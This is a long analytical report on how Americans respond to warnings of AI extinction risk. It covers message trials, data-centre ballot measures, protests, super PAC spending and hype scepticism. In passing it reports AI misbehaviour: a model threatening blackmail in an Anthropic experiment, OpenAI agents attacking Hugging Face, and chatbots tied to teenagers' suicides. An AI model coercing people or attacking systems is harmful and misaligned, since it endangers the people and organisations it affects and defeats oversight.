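The audience was also unusual. About 180 people had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and people who thought the idea silly had presumably stayed at home. The audience already thought the odds were even, whereas the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. A rise in this audience's estimate is weak evidence of how a random voter would respond.

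The survey also can't show that the arguments caused the rise. Attendees knew which answer the speaker would like, and most of the people around them were already worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the effect. A better test would have randomly assigned half of a mixed group to the talk and half to a lecture on something else.

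Nine of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers are plausibly easier to persuade, and most of the public are newcomers, but these 15 chose to attend and so may not be typical of the public.

### Frightening articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. A separate group of 97 Americans without a computing background read a "Doomsday" packet, with extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model threatened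 blackmail.

After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with the data about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had shifted than if it hadn't, though this ratio doesn't measure the size of the shift. The result on losing control of AI, the question closest to existential risk, was inconclusive. Participants rated different statements about control before and after reading, which makes a real change harder to detect. The study again compared the same people before and after, with no control group.

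*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, has the strongest design of these trials. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article on AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's view of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent called existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most.

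All three articles increased support for regulation. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible and were less convinced that regulation would work, which may have weakened its effect. Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could explain the differences.

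| Trial | People | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 500 | None | Average estimate of extinction up from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| AI Impacts, main round, 2024 | 500 | A dummy argument | 20% up, 15% down |
| Wilson | 100 | None | 79% say they are more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 | None | Mean estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday group, 2026 | 97 | None | Less favourable view of AI; unclear on loss of control |
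| Johanna | 1,200 | Yes, random | "Extremely high" risk: 9% after the frightening article, 2% in control group |

Several of these trials come from people who want the public to worry more. That is no reason to dismiss the trials, but the only one with a randomly assigned control group was a student's first study of this kind.

### Choosing between messages

The best-known evidence against talking about extinction measures which messages people find most compelling, not how hearing the arguments affects them. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential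 risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

In the detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second-to-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it did worst across all demographics.

This method forces people to choose between messages, which is useful if a campaign can afford only one advertisement. But it can't show whether a message changes anyone's mind. Someone who found all 18 messages convincing would still have to call one of them the least compelling each time. A message that ranks last can therefore still have an effect, and Johanna's experiment suggests that a message about extinction does. The test also didn't count signatures or letters to representatives.

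Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written message about extinction might also have scored higher.

Nobody has repeated the test since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but there is some evidence that the attack made extinction easier to discuss. The research firm Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated a script continuously as they heard it. The late July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For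 the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with a simple account of the attack, and the warning about catastrophe stopped sounding like scaremongering. Most participants had not heard of the attack before.

Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The account of the attack may explain most of the improvement, but the design can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

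The jobs theme could still beat the extinction theme in a new test. In the ABC poll of October 2026, after the summer's incidents, about twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. The October 2025 result is probably still a fair guide to which theme people prefer, but less reliable on the size of the gap.

### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. They concede that they infer all three from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI.

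The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to *terror management theory*, a reminder of death makes people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and play down the message. Some research on cancer care and advertising supports this. But if the theory applied here, a frightening article should backfire, and Johanna found that it raised concern the most. It also cut the share of people who called the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's.

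The theory could still be true despite this result, because trial participants agreed to read the article, whereas people at home can scroll past it. But the success of Drew Spartz's "murder" video suggests that people at home often don't scroll past such material.

The second barrier is a poor intuition for exponential growth. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. Someone who sees it reach two hours and expects another hour every four months will predict ten hours after three years, but the correct answer is 512. In experiments, even well-educated people who know about this mistake have made it.

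It is much less clear that misjudging exponential growth explains lack of concern about AI. A person who thinks progress will soon level off isn't making an arithmetic error, and teaching her about doubling won't change her mind. No trial seems to have tested whether correcting people's sense of growth makes them worry more.

The third barrier is that extinction has no link to anyone's life. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023, while news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots produced large peaks in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" rose alongside one of these stories in August 2025. Searches reflect curiosity more than opinion,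 but this evidence is at least directly about AI.

Making a risk feel closer doesn't always change what people want done about it. In two randomised experiments with 1,007 and 894 people, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story with an AI system about their own lives, involving either a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack against satellites. The risks felt closer to these people than to those who read an expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for protecting satellites was also 0.54 standard deviations higher than among those who read the expert's story, but support for science funding was only 0.16 higher, and was indistinguishable from support among people who wrote about something unrelated.

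Neither topic was AI risk. If few people have firm views on extinction risk from AI, as with satellites, a personal story might help a lot. If the risk has become a political issue, like science funding, a story might make the danger vivid without changing votes. Argyle et al. (2025) also found no evidence that political messages tailored to a person's traits and beliefs persuade much better than a single generic one.

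People who reject the concern give more ordinary reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the explanations of Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Many thought other threats were more pressing or that AI was not yet dangerous, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 per cent thought AI would stay under human control. These explanations don't refute terror management theory, because people can't easily report a defence mechanism, but a campaigner could respond to most of them with an argument.

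### Who delivers the message

Advocates often appeal to experts, and the trials disagree about whether this works. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. A simple explanation is that the text implied experts put the risk at around 5 per cent, while the public's average estimate was already 24 per cent, so many readers had a reason to lower theirs. In Wilson's pilot, the text about experts came second of four, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

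The Engagious groups suggest that the choice of expert matters. The heads of AI companies did not persuade conservatives, which fits Zaller's account of elite cues and Quinnipiac's finding that trust in these executives is low. Scientists with no commercial interest in AI might have been more persuasive, but Engagious does not report testing any.

Field cites about 100 interviews in which Vael Gates found that machine-learning researchers prefer material that is written by other machine-learning researchers and is more technical than philosophical. Members of the public in the Existential Risk Observatory trial generally trusted mainstream media channels more than YouTube channels. That is a problem for programmes that pay online creators, although people often watch things they say they don't trust.

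Women's views shifted more than men's in the Observatory's trial, and in Johanna's women were more supportive of a pause. This is some evidence against the common worry that the concern's best-known advocates, many of them male technologists, put other people off. But none of these studies isolated the effect of the messenger. A proper test would give everyone the same text and randomly attribute it to Hinton, Amodei, a senator or a local pastor.

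### How long the effect lasts

All the trials measured opinion within minutes or hours of people hearing the arguments. The only figure on duration comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which did not measure duration itself but remarked that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research. The summary does not give the period over which they persisted. If the same share persisted in the Observatory's own trial, the 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points.

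An effect that fades could still matter if people hear the argument repeatedly, as they did in September 2026, or if they do something lasting while they are worried. Johanna found small increases in people's stated intention to read more about the risk and to talk to others about it. Contacting the same participants a month later would have shown how many had done so.

### Which harm to lead with

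People who want to prevent extinction from AI disagree about whether to talk first about extinction or about nearer harms. Part of the best case for starting with nearer harms is that politicians won't defy a powerful industry until AI ranks higher among voters' priorities, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue. Voters already care about jobs and children. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

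Measures against nearer harms can also protect against larger ones. A parliament angry about a chatbot's role in a teenager's death might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, pay for damage and protect whistleblowers. An inspector who checks whether a model encourages suicide could later check whether it tries to escape. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the environmental movement, which combined campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy into one political cause.

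The case for leading with extinction is partly about honesty. Campaigners who fear human extinction but talk instead about AI's effects on homework and call centres are hiding their main reason, and opponents will eventually point this out. Wilson also thinks that most sceptics have never heard the argument properly, and if so, avoiding it ensures that they never will. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that leading with extinction doesn't much reduce concern about other harms.

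The more serious problem is that support won on jobs may not carry over to existential risk. A voter who fears for her job might be satisfied with retraining and unemployment pay, neither of which would prevent a loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their strategy could get no further than age limits for chatbots or other symbolic measures. In their focus groups, people rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The theme that did best in the message test may therefore be poor at getting people to act.

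The two goals could even conflict. Stopping AI development might cause a recession in a country that has invested so much in AI, and workers who joined the campaign because they feared losing their jobs would then have a reason to leave it.

Engagious recommends a compromise that starts with present problems, moves to the attack on Hugging Face and then to catastrophe, and ends with specific laws. It did not compare this order with a script that opened with extinction, so nobody knows whether the slow approach is necessary. But in its first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing, incident reports and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

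Much of the dispute is therefore about which policies would be enough. Someone who thinks that audits and off switches will keep AI under control can win support for them without mentioning extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think only an international ban on superintelligence would be enough, and a voter seems unlikely to accept the sacrifices a ban would require without being told what it was for. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to receive a message about jobs, a message about extinction or no message, then asking all of them whether they support retraining and whether they support a ban.

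## From worry to votes, protest and campaign money

In 2026 few American voters treated AI as a leading issue, and those who expected it to wipe out humanity were not much different in this respect. In the poll that Jain reported, taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction likely and 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. The two groups hardly overlapped, since 25 per cent of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

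Of all voters, 27 per cent thought AI would probably end the human race, and 25 per cent thought so but did not give AI a high rank. The remaining 2 per cent thought extinction likely and ranked AI high, which is about 2 in 27, or 7 per cent, of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73, or 5 per cent, ranked AI high. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore only slightly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

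The comparison is rough because the published figures are whole percentages, so the 2 per cent could be anything from just over 1 to just under 3. At the top of that range, 11 per cent of believers would have ranked AI highly, against 4 per cent of the others. At the bottom, believers would have been less likely than the others to do so. Even at the top of the range, about nine in ten believers cared more about two other issues.

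People can believe AI could cause extinction without making it a priority when they vote. They may think extinction is centuries away, or that no candidate can prevent it. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most of the industries they were asked about, but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. He also compared AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters.

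### What gets people to act

Jamil Davis organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida. In the autumn of 2026 he asked people on their doorsteps about their problems before he asked them to vote. He told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time.

Data centres are the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and most opposition to them has little to do with what the models might do. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain why in their own words, respondents most often cited harm to the environment (28 per cent), followed by quality of life (15 per cent), distrust of AI or the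 industry (13 per cent) and utility costs (10 per cent). The distrust category would probably include anyone who feared extinction, along with people who just disliked the companies.

Worries about jobs and children also mobilised people. In *Data centres to deepfakes*, Birnbaum and Allison described voters who blamed AI for higher electricity bills and expected it to take their jobs, and graduates in Arizona who booed the former head of Google when he brought up AI. A year before the midterms, Weigel had reported that Democrats were winning state and local races by promising to make data centres pay more for their energy. For many of them, attacking chatbots that gave children dangerous advice felt like attacking tobacco companies in the 1990s.

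Candidates soon took up the issue too. Politico counted no Democratic campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 in the 2026 campaign (reported in Hebrew by ynet, 2026). ynet attributes the success of the campaign for AI safety to translating an abstract fear of extinction into everyday problems. This may be true of the strategists, but many people in the towns concerned never had that fear.

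### Protesters, neighbours and unions

The groups that talk most about extinction draw few people to protests. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, the founder of its American branch, and Nate Soares both spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout outside Anthropic's office at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly white men.

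One of the protesters' demands was that company heads commit to a pause if everyone else does too. This condition answers the objection that a company which stops alone falls behind, but it makes the demand hard to chant. One sign demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "consistently candid", a joking reference to why OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in 2023.

Other activists held more than 40 protests during the congressional recess in August. Two participants wrote in *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, published by In These Times, that more than a thousand people took part, or roughly 25 per protest. The largest protest they mentioned drew over 300 people to the New York office of the data company Palantir, and police arrested young protesters at OpenAI's new office in Washington. The two participants wrote, "We are not afraid of AI or technology."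 The organisers wanted politicians to refuse the industry's money and stop the spread of data centres.

Neither kind of protest was large, but the local campaigns against data centres achieved far more. In Ypsilanti, Michigan, more than 100 people rallied on 8 August against a planned data centre for nuclear weapons research. Ten days later, the township's board suspended the construction of large electrical works for six months, and the local water board said it would refuse to supply data centres for up to a year. The University of Michigan still confirmed that it would build the data centre. Across the country, more than 500 local authorities had approved bans or temporary halts before the midterms, according to Truthout (2026).

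Part of the reason is that local officials can grant what neighbours demand. A planning board can quickly refuse a permit, and the residents who asked it to can see that they succeeded. But no board in Ypsilanti can stop OpenAI from training a model. The local campaigns also drew on existing organisations, as resource mobilisation theory would predict. In Memphis, Black-led environmental groups challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution. A study of Pennsylvania by the research institute Data & Society, which Truthout describes, found that opposition to data centres worked best when environmental, immigration and energy groups joined forces.

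Unions have the most direct means of pressure, because their members can stop work. The strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors in 2023 won limits on AI, including a rule that studios need an actor's consent to make a digital replica. But strikes can backfire. Clarissa Redwine, a former employee of the fundraising site Kickstarter, said that managers there used a long strike to experiment with AI, replaced a lot of work with it and later laid off many people. These disputes were about pay and control at work, so a union could win all its demands without making a superintelligent system any less likely.

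### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The petrol bomb attack that Chris Lehane blamed on inflammatory rhetoric took place at Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written about extinction from AI. According to Transformer, he had also posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord chat server, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist".

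PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anyone can post on a public server, so the messages are weak evidence that the group influenced him and no evidence that it knew of a plan. But Lehane's reaction showed that opponents would blame the attack on the whole movement's language.

Some organisations have been strict about violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down.

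People with no connection to AI safety were often less disapproving of the attack. Some Instagram users, many under their full names, praised the attacker or asked how to contribute to his bail. A few comments can't show how common this reaction was, but those who cheered seemed angry at billionaires. Police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the first attack. The two reportedly had no link to the 20-year-old, and police released them while the investigation continued.

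It is unclear whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely, because there is only one suspect and no trial evidence about his motives. Transformer concedes that a person who takes the warnings literally could conclude that burning down a company's headquarters is the lesser evil. But it argues that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that such reasoning would predict, and that a political movement gives angry people something else to do. The comparison is reasonable, though few climate scientists have said that everyone might be dead by the end of the decade.

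### The campaign money

Two networks of *super PACs* fought over AI in the midterms. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light national rules in place of separate state laws. Two former members of Congress founded Public First in response. It wanted stricter rules and wanted states to keep their own. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) called the contest a proxy war between OpenAI's investors and Anthropic.

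The donors behind the second network are hard to trace because it includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But HR NEWS (2026), citing The Intercept, reported that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

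Their most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, 39 per cent to 35. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing a CNBC analysis, put the spending at $8.3 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Other estimates of the spending for him range from $13 million to $19 million, depending partly on which of his supporters they include.

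Press totals for the whole campaign conflict even more.

| Source | What it covers | Industry side | Pro-regulation side |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, in WUWM | Congressional races, to June | $43.3m for both sides together | |
| CNBC, in UA.News | Federal filings, to 20 October | $34m | $39m |
| Politico, in ynet | The midterms | $27.9m | $44.4m |
| NDTV Profit | The midterms; partly the groups' own figures | At least $54m | Over $63m |
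| Scripps News | Money raised, not spent | $125m | $80m |

Most of the differences probably come from what each count leaves out. Federal filings show what committees spend for or against candidates for Congress. They omit state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, and the Texas state primaries, where a committee backed by Meta spent $1.2 million (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Public First's total of $63 million is its own figure and may also include other costs. Politico's figure for the industry may omit the general election, because it is close to the $27.4 million that UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives for Leading the Future's spending on primaries alone.

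CNBC's figures also don't add up. The parts sum to $73 million, but the stated total is about $78.5 million, of which 74 per cent went to primaries. That share is $58.1 million, which exactly matches the two primary figures, so the missing $5.5 million must have been spent outside the primaries. A fair summary is that the two sides reported spending between $70 million and $80 million on federal candidates, with the pro-regulation side ahead, and well over $100 million in total.

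This does not mean that critics of AI outspent the technology industry. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the elections, mostly for Republicans, and he had many reasons besides AI.

It is hard to say what the AI money achieved. In June, after the Bores race, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little for their spending. By November, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future had chosen many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Some of the group's candidates also did not share its aims. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

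Both networks largely withdrew from the general election. By late October they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to The Intercept's analysis. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that groups on the industry's side spent $4.8 million in South Carolina on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The industry had defeated Bores, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million.

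The advertisements would not have tested fear of extinction in any case. ArcaMax (2026) quoted some that did not mention AI, including one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. An early attack on Bores did criticise his AI law, but for creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules. A group that wants influence over a future legislator can help her win without persuading her voters about AI.

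### Forty votes out of forty-one

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, but they did not vote to build anything.

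Other counts differ slightly. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* gives 44 out of 45. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives 46 out of 47 for all of 2026, including votes before November. Trackers seem to disagree about which measures to include, but every count has one defeat.

Many of the measures applied only to projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of power, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Some required voters' approval for future projects. The measures were milder than some reports suggested, including one in Mother Jones that said voters elsewhere had either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which is sceptical of bans, also notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio.

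The towns that voted were not typical of the country either. More than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives, so they tended to reach the ballot where people were already organised against a project. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, voted for outright bans by 76 and 77 per cent. A statewide poll in October found a smaller majority, with 55 per cent of adults opposed to data centres in their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

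### What the exit polls can show

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 6 per cent who put AI among their top two issues in June, because an issue can be a major factor without being among a voter's top two. The Center for AI Safety noted that larger shares in the exit poll named government corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement.

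The question also combines AI and data centres, so people who vote for different reasons can all truthfully say that the two were a major factor. A voter whose electricity bill has gone up might choose a candidate who promises to make data centres pay for their own power. Another might choose the same candidate because he thinks superintelligence will kill his children. A builder might vote for the other candidate because he wants work on a new data centre.

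Probably few voters were like the builder, since 76 per cent in the same poll opposed a new data centre in their community. But this question doesn't distinguish Dana from her neighbour, so the share who voted out of fear of extinction could be close to zero or close to 56 per cent. To measure it, NBC would have had to ask about loss of control separately from bills and data centres.

Reporters made the problem worse by shortening the question. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reported the same result without mentioning AI, saying that 23 per cent called data centres a "crucial" factor and 33 per cent a "major" one. Campaigners could just as easily leave out the data centres and describe the result as a vote about AI.

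In CBS's own exit poll, "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans in the poll opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so for many of them this opposition did not decide their vote. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin before the election also found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

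Data centres may still have contributed to Republican defeats in some close races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50 per cent to 45.1 after calling him "the face of data centers", and a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had announced a stop to new permits but lost to a Democrat who wanted to halt construction. But voters were turning against Republicans nearly everywhere, including where data centres were not a major issue. Keith Durkin, whose institute ran the Ohio poll, cautioned against directly attributing the Senate result to data centres.

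The August survey in Talking Points Memo offers slightly better evidence. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This still doesn't show whether the opposition or the voting intention came first. Democratic candidates had spent months attacking data centres, so some people may have chosen a candidate and then adopted the candidate's opinion, as Zaller's account of elite cues would suggest.

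A few winning candidates mentioned extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans" were building bunkers while warning that their own creation could wipe out humanity. Listeners could take this as a warning about AI or as an attack on the rich.

### One movement or several?

Talking Points Memo described fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". The evidence mostly supports this, since the reasons people give for opposing data centres are largely local and some of the most active protesters deny being afraid of AI. In *Trump and technofascism took a hit — now we must act*, written after the election as AI shares were falling, the labour organiser Lerner (2026) proposed cutting off the industry's financing. His targets were billionaires, data centres and threats to democracy.

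The two groups also need different policies. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that a company blocked from building in one state can build in another state or country, and that engineers can make AI more capable without more computers. A town could therefore win every vote and barely change the risk of extinction. A treaty that stopped anyone from training a more powerful model might still leave many noisy data centres running the existing ones.

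Opposition to data centres does overlap somewhat with worry about AI. CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. In the CNBC survey that UA.News reported, 63 per cent of registered voters opposed a data centre within 10 miles of home and 52 per cent wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules. Between 15 and 52 per cent therefore held both views. But people can support a pause without fearing extinction, so the overlap between opposing data centres and fearing extinction could be much smaller.

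Advocates disagree about whether to build on this overlap. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will pass some law on AI and that whichever constituencies organise will shape it. He thinks people who fear extinction will never match the industry's money unless they join forces with people worried about jobs, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement for all of these causes would drop extinction, the hardest one to explain, and waste the credibility experts have built. After the election, the Senate began with electricity bills, which gives Leicht's view some support.

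Concern about existential risk from AI and opposition to data centres are best described as separate movements that sometimes act as allies, mainly among politicians and campaign committees. Greg Casar co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence and called the revolt against data centres an "early tremor" of something larger. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favour rules for both AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. There is much less sign of an alliance among the movements' members. The people at the Ypsilanti rally had little in common with those outside Anthropic's office.

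The alliance also depends on what the companies offer. Days before the election, Trump called on them to pay a "dividend" to communities near data centres, and claimed without evidence that such deals had made unpopular projects popular. Amazon promised cleaner backup generators and more openness about its water use. If Dana's only complaint is her electricity bill, a large enough payment could end her opposition, but it would give her neighbour no reason to change his mind. A pollster could ask opponents of a planned data centre whether they would still object if the company covered their bills and protected their water, then ask those who said yes what else worried them.

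## Scepticism about AI hype and its relation to fear of AI

Opponents of AI companies disagree about whether AI is dangerously powerful or hardly works. People who complain about "AI hype" may mean that AI cannot do what companies claim, that it will not earn back what investors have spent on it, that the risk of extinction is negligible, or that warnings of extinction are advertising. These claims need different evidence, and people who hold one often reject another.

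### Four claims under one name

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI cannot do what its makers claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn patterns in text, but he thinks they have no reliable model of the world and so invent facts and fail at problems unlike those in their training data. He doubts that making them larger will fix this. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further, treating "AI" as a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of software and arguing that a chatbot's sentences seem intelligent because readers supply the meaning. A milder 2023 essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, described AI as one more step in the growing use of data and mathematics. It credited AI's supposed discoveries to scientists who had put old problems into a form that computers could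 handle.

AI could work well and still lose money. In 2024 Jim Covello, a research head at the bank Goldman Sachs, pointed out that companies planned to spend about $1 trillion on AI. The early internet was cheap, so Amazon could undercut bookshops, but AI was expensive from the start. Covello thought it would have to solve very complex problems to pay for itself.

Yann LeCun thinks the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, although he expects machines to surpass people eventually. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. They said that people got that wish from evolution and that nobody has to build it into a machine. This does not answer Carlsmith's argument, in which an AI seeks power only as a means to some other goal. LeCun's better reply is that engineers will make AI safe by correcting it gradually, as they did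 with jet engines, but this depends on early failures being small enough to learn from.

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but presents the promised benefits as dangers. For example, if a company boasts that its adverts can control people's minds, a critic who warns of mind control is repeating the sales pitch. Vinsel doesn't say that such critics are dishonest. Others make the stronger claim that AI companies deliberately spread warnings to sell AI.

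### Rejecting the hype and wanting restrictions

Any of the four claims can be true while the others are false. A technology can be both unprofitable and dangerous, as nuclear weapons are, and a company can profit from a correct warning. Even if today's AI is weak, it is not necessarily safe, because later systems may be strong, or people may trust a weak system with something important.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that summarises patients' records but sometimes leaves out an allergy. A nurse who thinks AI is oversold has more reason to want the program off the wards than a colleague who believes the seller's claims. Gary Marcus reasons similarly. He signed the pause letter of March 2023 and two months later asked the US Senate for safety reviews before companies release AI systems widely.

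Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt the extinction risk from AI and call for regulation of its present harms. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some, for instance, defined the danger in terms of machines becoming conscious, which Carlsmith's argument does not require. But the review left out books and reports, where much of the best case for concern appears, so it is a better criticism of the academic literature than of the concern itself.

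The campaign group Fight for the Future distrusts AI executives but believes the warning that AI is dangerous. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, demanded strict regulation. She wanted lawmakers to take advice from independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid rules that would entrench the largest companies.

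President Trump is nearly the opposite of a hype sceptic. He thinks AI is powerful enough that America must not fall behind China, yet he calls the danger a hoax. Cumhuriyet, a Turkish newspaper, reported that he described talk of AI getting out of control as a sick conspiracy.

| | Are AI's abilities oversold? | Is extinction a real risk? | Should governments restrict AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Yes | Unlikely, but he does not dismiss it | Yes |
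| LeCun | Yes, for language models | No | Perhaps some products, but not research |
| Bareis and colleagues | Yes | Speculative | Yes, because of present harms |
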